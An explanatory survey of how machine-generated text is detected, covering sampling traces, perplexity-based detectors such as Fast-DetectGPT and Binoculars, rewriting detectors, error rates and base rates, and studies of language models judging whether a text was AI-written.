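# Detecting and filtering machine-generated text, and how search engines handle generated web pages

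## What detecting machine-written text involves

Machine-generated text is text whose wording a language model produced, with little or no human rewriting. A detector is a program that scores how likely a text is to be machine-generated. Teachers run detectors on essays, and employers, publishers and forum moderators run them on applications, manuscripts and posts. Search engines face the same problem with web pages, on a much larger scale. A detector gives a score rather than a yes-or-no answer, and how useful that score is depends a great deal on what someone wants to do with it.

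### How a model writes, and why that leaves traces

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). To write, software picks one token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole document is the product of all the steps, where the bar means "given":

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

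The rule for picking tokens affects the quality of the text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that always choosing the most probable text made GPT-2, OpenAI's model of that year, repeat the same phrase in loops. Drawing tokens at random in exact proportion to their probabilities made the text incoherent. They attributed this incoherence to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each very unlikely, which together come up often enough to derail a passage.

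Operators usually exclude the least probable tokens or make them less likely to be chosen. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the size of the set varies with the context. Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the most probable tokens. For example, if three candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

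Text generated with a top-p cut-off contains only tokens from the top-p set, while people sometimes choose tokens outside it, and this difference is measurable. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) explains that if each token of a human text has probability p of falling inside the set, all n tokens fall inside it with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.96, that is about 1.7% at 100 tokens and about one in 700 million at 500. Only the generator's own probabilities show exactly where the cut-off was, so a detector built on another model has to approximate those probabilities.

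Generated text can still be detected when the generator keeps the tail of unlikely words. In training, a model only continues human text. When it continues its own output, small oddities accumulate and the text drifts further from human language as it gets longer, an effect called exposure bias. Zellers and colleagues found detection hardest when the generator removed only part of the tail, with p, the share of probability kept, at roughly 0.94 to 0.98.

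Those were raw models. Chatbots are trained further, through instruction tuning on examples of requests and good answers, and often on human preferences between answers. This training seems to leave its own traces, whatever the sampling rule. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave 28 models the opening of a professional short story and compared the author's next sentence with the model's, sampled without cutting off the tail. The human sentence was typically two to four times as surprising, measured by the model's own probabilities. Instruction tuning usually raised this ratio (from 2.2 to 3.9 for one small Gemma model on *New Yorker* stories), though it barely changed for Llama-3.1-8B. For essays and news, the tuned models' ratio was around three.

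A model tends to assign higher probability to its own output, a bias Sui acknowledges and checks for with a separate scoring model. The result is also the opposite of what was found in 2019, when untrimmed GPT-2 output was less predictable than human prose. One likely reason is that Sui asked for only one sentence at a time after human text, which left little room for the output to drift.

Machine-written text also differs from human writing in grammar and vocabulary. Reinhart and Markey (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, found that instruction-tuned models fail to match the conventions of the genres they write in. According to the summary of their figures in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), such models used present participial clauses ("smiling, she left") two to five times as often as people did, and GPT-4o used "camaraderie" and "palpable" at more than 100 times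 the human rate. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven tuned models on five kinds of writing, and none matched the human mix of linguistic features, even when shown three examples of human writing.

Evidence on tuning suggests that better models are not necessarily harder to detect. Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF*, studied Llama-7B before and after training on preferences and found that the output after training was better, but also longer, more repetitive and easier to detect. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compared two generations of models on news prose and found that the 2025 models had a narrower vocabulary and less varied sentence structure than the older ones, while human news writing had not changed.

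### Scores, thresholds and errors

Perplexity is the usual measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Calculating it means averaging the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave each token, flipping the sign and exponentiating. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Predictable text has low perplexity, but this is only a hint of machine authorship because plenty of human writing is predictable too. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) gives the extreme case of a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which is the same whoever writes it.

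A detector flags a text as machine-generated when its score reaches a chosen threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts the detector flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of machine-generated texts it misses. A stricter threshold flags fewer texts, which reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and a looser one does the reverse.

To measure a detector's performance without choosing a threshold, researchers often use AUROC, the chance that a random machine text scores above a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. But two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different amounts of machine text at a low false-positive rate, which is what a user most needs to know. If a detector scores 90% of machine texts above every human text and the other 10% below every human text, its AUROC is 0.9, and it can catch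 90% of machine text with no false positives. If a detector instead scores 10% of human texts above every machine text and the other 90% below every machine text, its AUROC is also 0.9, but it catches no machine text at any threshold with a false-positive rate under 10%.

How far to trust a flag depends on both the detector's error rates and the base rate, the share of machine-generated texts in the collection. For example, if 5% of 10,000 web pages are machine-generated, a detector that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of human pages will flag 400 of the 500 generated pages and 95 of the 9,500 human ones. Roughly one flag in five is then wrong. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the detector would make the same 400 correct flags and only about one mistake. If the false-positive rate stayed at 1% but only 0.5% of the pages were generated, the same detector would produce about 100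 wrong flags and only 40 correct ones.

### Four different jobs

"AI detection" covers at least four jobs, which tolerate different errors.

Judging a single document, such as a student's essay, leaves the least room for error. The text may be short, there may be no other evidence, and a false accusation can do serious harm. A detector used this way needs a very low false-positive rate, even if that means missing a lot of machine-written text.

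A website is easier to judge than a single page because evidence adds up across pages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on GPT-2, describes a test in which a detector missed most of the output of specially adapted GPT-2 models but almost never flagged human text. The report concludes that suspicion is reasonable if even one or two percent of the texts from one actor are flagged as fake. This holds only when false positives are very rare. On a human-written site of 300 pages, a false-positive rate of 0.01% produces 0.03 wrong flags on average, so five flags would be hard to attribute to chance. At a rate of 1%, the average is three, so five flags are weak evidence. Pages on one site also often share an author or a template, so a detector that misjudges one page may well misjudge many.

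Analysts can estimate the share of generated text in a large collection without knowing which pages are generated. The detector's error rates can be quite high, provided someone has measured them. In the example above, the detector flagged 495 of 10,000 pages, or 4.95%. Subtracting the 1% false-positive rate, then dividing by the difference between the flagging rates for generated and human pages (80% minus 1%), gives the true share of 5%. A wrong assumption about the error rate distorts the estimate. If the detector actually flags 2% of human pages but the analyst assumes 1%, the estimate rises to 6.2%. In a collection with very little generated text, an error of that size could account for the whole finding.

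The fourth job is to estimate how much a language model changed a human's draft. AI-edited text, which a person wrote and a model then polished or rewrote, has no correct yes-or-no label, so false positives and false negatives aren't well defined until someone decides how much editing makes a text count as machine-generated. Slightly misjudging the amount of editing matters less than confusing a grammar check with a full rewrite.

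### Detectors from 2019 to 2023

GPT-2 prompted the first wave of work on detecting machine-written text. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 and held back the larger versions for months because it was worried about fake news and spam. By June, two research groups had published detectors.

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) presented a tool that helps a human reader judge whether a text was machine-generated. It colours each word by its rank among a language model's predictions: green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for anything lower. Generated passages were mostly green and yellow, while human texts used words from outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often. The colours raised the accuracy of 35 students from 54%, which is close to guessing, to 72%.

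The other group, Zellers and colleagues, automated detection. They built Grover, a model that writes news articles, and then trained it to classify text using labelled examples of human and machine writing. Grover detected its own articles with 92% accuracy, against 73% for the best detectors built on other models. Accuracy fell below 81% when the generator was larger than the detector, and rose above 98% when the detector was larger. They expected an "arms race", and argued for releasing strong generators so that defenders could use them too.

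In November 2019 OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 together with a detector for it, built on RoBERTa, a language model of a different design. Solaiman and colleagues report about 95% accuracy on a test set that was half human and half GPT-2 text. Accuracy was below 90% on texts shorter than about 70 English words. If the 5% error rate were the same for human and machine text, the detector would correctly flag 475 of the 10,000 pages above and wrongly flag another 475.

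After ChatGPT arrived in November 2022, schools suddenly wanted detectors. OpenAI launched a classifier on 31 January 2023. On a test set of English texts, it caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, even though OpenAI had set the threshold to keep false positives low. On 10,000 pages, 500 of them AI-written, those rates would mean 130 correct flags and 855 wrong ones. OpenAI called the test set a "challenge set", so the classifier may have performed better on ordinary text. OpenAI withdrew the tool on 20 July 2023, citing its "low rate of accuracy".

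*Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues, 2023) came out the same summer and shaped opinion at the time more than any other study. The researchers ran 54 documents through 14 tools between March and May. The best tool, from the plagiarism-checking company Turnitin, scored 76% when only clear, correct verdicts counted, and 81% under more lenient scoring. The researchers called the tools "neither accurate nor reliable" and advised against using them in academic settings.

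Half of the documents behind the headline number had been altered in some way. On average, the tools correctly classified 94% of unaltered human texts, and 63% and 70% of two sets of unaltered ChatGPT texts. Their accuracy was 69% on human texts that software had translated into English, 30% on ChatGPT texts that a person had edited, and 15% on ChatGPT texts that a paraphrasing tool had rewritten. On the 27 unaltered documents, Turnitin, Check For AI and the old GPT-2 detector each got 26 right. With only nine documents per category, that figure is weak evidence, but it suggests that the best tools of 2023 failed mainly on disguised and edited text.

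A single accuracy score also reveals little about the kinds of errors an individual tool makes. Content at Scale classified every document as human-written, so it scored 33% while catching none of the 36 machine texts. GPTZero missed only 3 of those 36, but it flagged 9 of the 18 human-written documents as suspect, six of them translations. Weber-Wulff and colleagues concluded that a detector's output should never be the only basis for an accusation. But the best detectors have since improved greatly on unaltered text. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports at least 97% accuracy across eight variants of a modern model.

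## Detectors that measure how predictable a text is

A zero-shot detector uses an existing language model to compute a statistic about a text, and needs no training on labelled examples of human and machine writing. The simplest detectors measure how predictable the words are. Later ones compare that figure with how predictable such a text should be, and most progress since 2023 has come from better ways of estimating this baseline.

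All these detectors need a scoring model, a language model that assigns a probability to each token in the text. Detection is easiest in the "white-box" setting, where the scoring model is the model that wrote the text. Usually that model is unknown or private, so the detector uses a different one, which researchers call the "black-box" setting.

### Likelihood and rank

The most basic score is the average log-likelihood over the n tokens of a text:

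score = (1/n) × Σ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

The score is the negative logarithm of the text's perplexity, so a high score means the text is predictable. The detector flags any text that scores above its threshold.

Rank scores use each token's place in the model's list of predictions, where rₜ is 1 for the top prediction, 2 for the next and so on:

average rank = (1/n) × Σ rₜ  
average log-rank = (1/n) × Σ log rₜ

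A low average log-rank suggests that a machine wrote the text. Taking the logarithm keeps one unusual word from dominating the average. In a 100-token text, a surname that ranks 20,000th might add 200 to the average rank but only about 0.1 to the average log-rank.

*Detecting the Machine* (2026) scored text with five small models of the GPT-2 generation and found that they gave machine-generated text systematically lower perplexity than human writing. This difference is more useful for detecting some kinds of text than others. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (Quaremba, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested average log-likelihood as a detector on a benchmark that includes disguised text, and reported an AUROC of 0.89 on Yelp reviews but only 0.58 on news.

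A single predictability threshold can't work for both legal notices and poems, because legal notices are far more predictable, whether a person or a machine writes them.

### DetectGPT and its faster successor

*DetectGPT* (2023) gets its baseline from altered copies of the text itself. A second model blanks out some of the words (around 15% of the tokens) and fills the gaps with plausible alternatives. The detector does this about 100 times, scores every copy, and subtracts the average from the score of the original:

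d(x) = log P(x) − average of log P(x̃) over the copies x̃

For example, if a text has a log-probability of −300 and its reworded copies average −325, the gap is 25. If another text also has a log-probability of −300 but its copies average −302, the gap is only 2. The two texts are equally predictable, but only the first looks machine-generated. A model's output already consists of wording to which the model assigns high probability, so almost any change makes it less probable, whereas changes to a person's wording can raise or lower the probability. Machine text tends to sit near a local peak of the log-probability function, where the curvature is negative.

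The method is slow, because changing one early word changes the probabilities of all the words after it, and the scoring model has to read each copy from scratch. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, found a way to do without the copies. (They speak of "positive" curvature, but they mean the same peak.) When a model reads a text once, it produces probabilities for every possible token at every position. That is enough to work out how probable a typical choice would have been at each position, with the preceding words left as they are. The score is

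d(x) = (log P(x) − μ) / σ

where μ is the log-probability that alternative tokens would have on average, added up over all positions, and σ is the standard deviation of that total. A separate sampling model can supply the alternatives, or the scoring model can do both jobs.

Suppose the same model supplies the alternative tokens and scores the text, and at each of 100 positions it gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The average log-probability of a token drawn from this distribution is −0.90, so the expected total for the text, μ, is −90, and the standard deviation of that total, σ, is 5.6. A text that uses the most likely token 80 times, the second 15 times and the third 5 times has a log-probability of about −70. This is 3.4 standard deviations above μ, so the text scores 3.4. A text that uses them 60, 30 and 10 times scores zero. Bao and colleagues found that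 machine passages typically scored around 3 and human passages close to 0.

With this method, text sampled exactly according to the scoring model's probabilities scores zero on average, even though a machine generated it. Generated text scores well above zero only if its generator favours likely tokens more strongly than the scoring model does. Preventing the generator from choosing the least likely tokens has this effect, and chatbot training often seems to as well.

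With a single model, the numerator of the formula is log-likelihood plus entropy, the model's average uncertainty about what comes next. On text from five open models, entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, and log-likelihood alone had 0.87. The combined score reached 0.99. Entropy is therefore very useful for interpreting the likelihood, even though it doesn't indicate authorship by itself.

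The table gives AUROC figures from Bao and colleagues. The five open models each scored their own text. GPT-Neo, a small open model from 2021, scored the text from ChatGPT and GPT-4.

| Method | Five open models | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-likelihood | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Average log-rank | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| DetectGPT | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

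DetectGPT did worse than plain log-likelihood when it had to use a stand-in for the model that wrote the text. Fast-DetectGPT did much better in that setting, and it took 4 minutes to do a job that took DetectGPT 22 hours. Its AUROC figures slightly overstate how well Fast-DetectGPT would work in practice. It caught 87% of ChatGPT's stories at a false-positive rate of 1%, but catching 89% of GPT-4's stories meant a false-positive rate of nearly 10%.

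### Binoculars

In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) start from what they call the capybara problem. If someone asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, the answer is unsurprising given the request. But a detector has only the answer, and the unusual pairing of "capybara" and "astrophysics" gives that text high perplexity. A detector that relies on perplexity alone would therefore classify it as human.

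Binoculars deals with this by using two closely related models, by default Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, the version tuned to follow instructions. Write p for the probabilities from Falcon-7B and q for those from Falcon-7B-Instruct. The detector then computes two averages over the L tokens of the text:

log perplexity = −(1/L) × Σᵢ log q(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)  
log cross-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σᵢ Σᵥ p(v | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) × log q(v | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

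The log perplexity is the surprise, to the tuned model, of the words that are actually there. The log cross-perplexity is the surprise, to the same model, of the words that the base model would have predicted in the same places (the inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary). The Binoculars score is the ratio:

score = log perplexity / log cross-perplexity

A text with a log perplexity of 2.1 and a log cross-perplexity of 2.5 scores 0.84, below a threshold near 0.90, so the detector flags it. A text with 2.6 for both scores 1.0 and passes. A text written by a person on a routine subject, with 2.1 for both, also scores 1.0 and passes. No threshold on perplexity alone could separate this text from the flagged one, because they have the same perplexity.

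Dividing helps because an unusual topic usually raises both the perplexity and the cross-perplexity. After a passage mentions a capybara at a telescope, many continuations are plausible, so the predictions spread out and the expected surprise rises along with the actual surprise. Hans and colleagues tested a GPT-4 passage on this subject. Its log perplexity was 2.20, above the average for human text, but its score was 0.73, which implies a log cross-perplexity of about 3.0. The correction is incomplete because the first appearance of a word that the earlier text gives no hint of raises the perplexity at that position but not the cross-perplexity, since the models make their predictions before they reach the word.

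Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars both compare how surprising the actual words are to a language model with the surprise expected in that context. Fast-DetectGPT takes the difference between the two and divides it by its standard deviation, while Binoculars takes their ratio.

Hans and colleagues report that Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's news articles, stories and student essays at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, without seeing any ChatGPT text beforehand. Asking a Llama model to write like a pirate raised the share of missed texts by only one percentage point. Random strings of tokens scored about 1.35, well on the human side, since no working language model would produce them. On the harder benchmark where Quaremba and colleagues measured 0.58 for log-likelihood on news, Binoculars scored 0.87.

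The threshold of 0.90 is a compromise between false positives and false negatives, and doesn't by itself produce a false-positive rate of 0.01%. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), a study of machine-generated websites, applied nearly the same threshold (0.902) to about 8,000 web pages from before ChatGPT and flagged 5.4% of them. So "zero-shot" describes only how the score is computed, and choosing a sensible threshold still requires a set of texts whose authorship is known.

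### Detectors that rewrite the text

Some detectors have a language model write new text based on the passage being tested, then compare the two. RAIDAR (Generative AI Detection via Rewriting, 2024) and L2D (Learn-to-Distance, 2026) ask a model to revise the passage and measure how much the revision differs from the original. A model tends to change machine-generated prose less than human writing, because the wording is already close to what it would produce. A simple score is the number of edits divided by the length of the text, where a low value suggests that a machine wrote it. L2D instead learns its measure of distance from examples. DNA-GPT (2023) cuts the passage off partway, has a model write several new endings, and compares their probabilities with that of the original ending.

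The extra compute goes into generating text. A model can score a 500-token passage in one pass, with all positions processed at once. To rewrite the passage, it has to produce around 500 tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before. He and Govindan found that L2D took about six times as much compute to run as Binoculars.

Whether RAIDAR or Binoculars works better depends on the text. In tests by Quaremba and colleagues, RAIDAR beat Binoculars on Chinese social media posts, with an AUROC of 0.92 against 0.74, but on Reddit text it was close to guessing (0.54) while Binoculars scored 0.94. The two approaches seem to pick up partly different traces. When He and Govindan combined Binoculars with other detectors, the only combinations that clearly improved on Binoculars alone included L2D.

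### Short texts, other languages and famous passages

All these scores are averages or sums over tokens, so the noise cancels out only when there are enough tokens. In the Fast-DetectGPT example above, cutting the text from 100 tokens to 25 halves the score from 3.4 to 1.7, because the gap shrinks by a factor of four and the standard deviation only by a factor of two. He and Govindan cite a test in which Binoculars missed 4% of machine texts at 256 tokens and 20% at 128. The scoring model also has little context for predicting the opening words, so they are especially noisy, and they make up a larger part of a short text.

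Accuracy depends on language because the scoring model has to be good at predicting ordinary writing in that language. Hans and colleagues found that in languages poorly represented in web data, Binoculars rarely flagged human text but missed much of the machine text. They suspect the cause is the Falcon models it uses, which are weak in those languages, and expect that a better multilingual pair would catch more. On social media posts, Quaremba and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.81 for Binoculars in English, 0.75 in German, 0.74 in Chinese and 0.71 in Russian. Even the English score is poor, so language can't be the only problem with these posts.

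The kind of writing task can matter even more. On a benchmark of four tasks, including summarization, Binoculars scored between 0.49 and 0.63, hardly better than guessing. A summary reuses much of its source's wording, which may make human and generated summaries harder to tell apart.

These detectors can also mistake famous human-written passages for machine-generated text, because a scoring model that has seen a text many times in training can predict it almost word for word. Binoculars gave the US Constitution a score of 0.76, well inside the machine range, and classified three of the eleven famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried as machine-generated. The system built by He and Govindan flagged a website that hosts the Bible.

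Dividing by the cross-perplexity doesn't prevent this. Suppose both models give the correct next word of a memorised text a probability of 0.95 and a single alternative 0.05. The actual surprise is then 0.05 and the expected surprise about 0.20, a ratio of roughly a quarter. Although both numbers are small, the ratio is low because the text takes the top choice every time. Hans and colleagues argue that this behaviour is consistent for a detector of text that a model would be likely to produce, and that it may even be welcome in a plagiarism check. But a filter that used the ratio to remove machine text from training data would throw out some of the most widely copied human writing.

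### Why text from newer models scores as human

The most serious failure was in He and Govindan's test on generated websites, where text from five 2026 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had median Binoculars scores of 0.94 to 0.98. Sites written by some other 2026 models were still mostly detectable. He and Govindan don't identify a cause, and more than one explanation fits.

The most likely explanation is that the scoring models are out of date. Hans and colleagues suspected that Binoculars worked on unfamiliar models because language models of the time had nearly the same design and were trained on much the same web text. The Falcon models date from 2023. If newer models differ more from them, their word choices will be less typical by Falcon's probabilities, even if they are entirely typical of the newer models. This would also fit Sui's finding that tuned models write very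 predictably by their own probabilities, since a text can be predictable under the model that wrote it but not under an older one. The table above may show an early case of this, since every method did worse on GPT-4 than on ChatGPT when GPT-Neo did the scoring.

Another candidate is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results rather than directly training it to imitate text. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that this training separates a model's behaviour from the likelihoods that many tests rely on, but it concerns a different task, finding out whether a model saw certain material in training. In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, by contrast, the untuned base version was the hardest to detect of eight model variants, while the detector caught some of the tuned and reasoning versions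 every time. That detector tracks how predictability varies through a text, so the result doesn't directly apply to Binoculars, but it makes it hard to blame tuning in general.

The capybara problem may also contribute. Current models often write after long instructions and pages of hidden reasoning, none of which is available to the detector. Nobody seems to have tested how much this matters.

### Attempts at repair

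If old scoring models are the main problem, they can be replaced with newer ones. *SPADE* (2026) runs Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT with pairs of models from the newer LLaMA-3.1 and Qwen3 families, as well as Falcon. The strongest commercial models are harder to use for scoring because their owners reveal the probabilities of only a few top tokens, if any. *Glimpse* (2024) estimates the rest. In its example, the word after "President" is "Joe" with probability 0.37, "Biden" with 0.24 and "Donald" with 0.11. If only those figures were available, Glimpse would estimate how the remaining 0.28 is spread over the rest of the vocabulary, so that Fast-DetectGPT can calculate its baseline.

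Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Detection Scores*, keep the scoring model and try to clean up its output. They observe that the scores of neighbouring tokens tend to be similar, and that scores near the start of a text jump around. Their method, Markov-informed calibration, turns each token's score into a probability that the token is machine-generated, then adjusts it towards its neighbours. Formally, it looks for the labelling of tokens as human or machine that has the lowest total cost:

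cost = Σ −log P(label of token t) + Σ over neighbouring pairs (+w if the labels differ, −w if they match)

An exact solution requires comparing 2ᴺ labellings for N tokens, so the method approximates it by updating all the probabilities over a few rounds. With w = 0.5, a token with probability 0.4 between two neighbours at 0.9 moves to about 0.77 after one round. Another weight, which increases along the text, reduces the influence of the first few tokens. The full version learns four values of w from labelled examples, so the detector is no longer strictly zero-shot, but with only four values there is very little risk of overfitting.

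The gains are sometimes large. On student essays, the method raised the share of machine text that log-likelihood caught at a 1% false-positive rate from 52% to 78%. It raised DetectGPT's average AUROC on the same essays from 0.44, which is worse than guessing, to 0.92. It can also make detection worse. Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC on the essays rose from 0.69 to 0.80, but its AUROC on Claude's essays fell from 0.75 to 0.59.

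The main tests used older generators such as ChatGPT and Llama-2, so it is unclear whether calibration helps with 2026 models. It may not, because smoothing can reveal a difference hidden by noise, but if the scoring model gives a new model's tokens human-like scores throughout, averaging those scores with their neighbours' will only produce a steadier human-like score.

Other fixes use a different signal. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) shuffles the text and measures how its perplexity changes, on the assumption that scrambling affects human and machine prose differently. On RAID, a large benchmark from 2024, it wrongly flagged 0.1% of human texts, compared with 0.5% for Binoculars, and missed fewer machine texts in four of eight kinds of writing. This advantage was over generators from 2024 or earlier, most of which Binoculars could already catch. NTS, a 2026 method that *SPADE* also runs, scores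 the same text at a high and a low temperature and uses the difference. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) proposes changing the context in which the model scores the words.

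## Using language models themselves as detectors

The detectors described so far use only a language model's probabilities. Three other methods use the model more directly. One can ask a chatbot who wrote a text, read the numbers a model computes internally while processing the text, or train a model further as a dedicated classifier. For years, asking was clearly the worst method and training the best. By the end of 2026, the strongest chatbots had caught up with the best dedicated classifier, though weaker chatbots still do badly.

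### Asking a model

In May 2026 the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize faced accusations of using AI, though the prize later cleared the author. *Granta*, the magazine that had published the story, investigated by asking Anthropic's chatbot Claude, and drew a lot of mockery for it. Most research up to then supported the criticism.

Burger, Talley and Trotter (2025), in *Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?*, collected 25 texts on computer science topics from each of three models (GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They then asked each model whether a person or an AI had written them, and the models were right 92% to 100% of the time. But on 25 human texts from before 2020, Claude wrongly flagged 28% as AI, Gemini 32% and GPT-4 88%. GPT-4's high score on machine text is therefore very little evidence that it can tell the two apart, since a detector that labels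 almost everything as AI will catch almost all AI text.

The good results on machine text also depended on the models writing in their default style. Burger and colleagues asked the models to answer again but sound less like an AI. Of its own 25 texts, Gemini then recognised only 1 and Claude 4, while GPT-4 still caught 22. In five of the nine pairings of writer and detector, the detector caught four texts or fewer. The samples are small, and each model judged each text only once, but the differences in detection are too large to put down to chance. The models' stated confidence was no help either, with GPT-4's averaging 90% when it was right and 89% when it was wrong.

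A much bigger study, *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), shows how quickly this changed. Yuan, Guo and colleagues had 15 models write 1,000 texts each, to prompts that matched 1,000 human texts in theme and style. Every model then judged all 16,000 texts, producing 233,428 usable verdicts. The table gives average error rates by the age of the judging model. The share of missed texts is a range because it depends on how new the writing model was.

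| Detecting models | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 (two models) | 13.0% | 82–84% |
| 2024–25 (five models) | 36.5% | 40–48% |
| 2026 (eight models) | 3.6% | 6–13% |

The oldest models labeled nearly everything as human. The 2024–25 models caught more machine text but also flagged over a third of the human texts. Only the 2026 models kept both kinds of error low, and even their average error rates are too high for most purposes. In the earlier example of 10,000 web pages, 500 of them generated, a false-positive rate of 3.6% means 342 wrong flags and at most 470 correct ones.

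The 2026 models varied widely around the average. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 99.2% of the time overall. MiMo V2.5 Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, was right only 73% of the time when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the machine-generated texts.

The strongest evidence for asking a language model whether a text is machine-generated comes from Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, published in December. They tested 72 models released since July 2024, giving each model one document at a time and a fixed prompt, with no web access or examples. The prompt asked for quoted evidence, then for estimates of how much of the prose and how much of the ideas came from an AI. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy on the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 75% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Accuracy correlated strongly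 with a model's general capability (0.94 across 61 models).

Desai and colleagues also ran ten of the models on more than 36,000 documents and compared them with Pangram 4.1, a commercial trained detector. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram both caught 97% of the fully machine-generated texts. Out of 9,687 English texts written by humans, Gemini flagged one and Pangram none. GPT-6.1 Sol was about as accurate and cost $27 per 1,000 documents, against $376 for Pangram at its list price. One of the researchers works at Pangram, though the price comparison is unfavorable to the company.

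A false-positive rate of 0.01% is several hundred times lower than the 3.6% in the table, partly because Yuan and colleagues averaged over weaker models and asked for short texts, typically 150 to 300 words, while the documents in the December study averaged 751. Desai and colleagues also left out human texts whose authorship they had reason to doubt, which is sensible but makes their test data cleaner than real-world text.

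Most of their documents came from public benchmarks, so the models may have seen some of them in training, but this doesn't seem to have mattered much. Accuracy on 200 stories from after the models' training was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. The models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the recent news articles that Pangram classified as human. Some of those flags may be correct, because nobody can be sure that a news article from late 2026 is free of machine text.

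### Why a model doesn't remember what it wrote

Generating a text leaves no record in a language model that would help it recognise the text later as its own. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same, and its intermediate calculations do not carry over into a new conversation. If someone pastes the text into a new chat, the model receives it as a string of tokens like any other.

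A model can identify its own writing only from style, using what it learned in training about how different models write. It is at a disadvantage in recognizing its own text because most of its training data was written before it existed, and the data contains far more text from earlier models than from the model itself.

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models from 2025, each of which had written 100 short texts and 100 longer ones. Given a list of the ten candidates, the models named the right author 10.3% of the time at one length and 10.9% at the other, where guessing would give 10%. They named a GPT or Claude model for 94% of the short texts and 98% of the long ones, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. When asked only whether they had written a text themselves, the models were right on average 82% of the time for short texts and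 72% for long ones, while answering "no" every time would have been right 90% of the time.

The models' written reasoning shows some of what went wrong. GPT-5 ruled itself out as a candidate because, based on its training, "gpt-5 isn't released yet". Other models took good writing as a sign of GPT or Claude. According to Bai and colleagues, GPT-4.1 always named itself, which would be correct for all of its own texts even if it recognised none of them.

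The best models of late 2026 do better than this, at least at naming the company. Without a list of candidates, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts that Desai and colleagues generated with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their explanations mention habits such as Claude's spaced dashes and GPT's missing serial commas.

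The mistakes are consistent with the models using knowledge of style from training, without memory. Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half of the texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts by 24 models released in 2026. Fable 5.2 correctly identified one of 1,792 texts from the 2026 models. Similarly, for human authors, Opus 5.5 identified the writers of 92% of recent stories by people it rated as very familiar, but under 2% of texts by people it rated as completely unfamiliar.

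Detectors are also poor at recognizing texts from less familiar labs. Even Fable 5.2 named the right lab for only 35% of the texts from the eight companies outside the big three. The detectors attributed nearly all the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. Fable 5.2 had correctly named Moonshot for 93% of the texts by an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, so the detectors' tendency to guess famous names may not explain the error. Desai and colleagues suspect distillation, in which a company trains its model on another model's output and the new model picks up the other's style. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of doing this with Claude.

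Models also have no general advantage in telling their own writing from human writing. Yuan and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on its own texts with its accuracy on texts by other models of the same generation. Four of the 15 models did significantly better on their own texts, and three did significantly worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best detector overall, was one of the three that did worse. Its accuracy was 94% when it had written the machine texts and at least 98.6% when any other model had written them.

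### Right answers for wrong reasons

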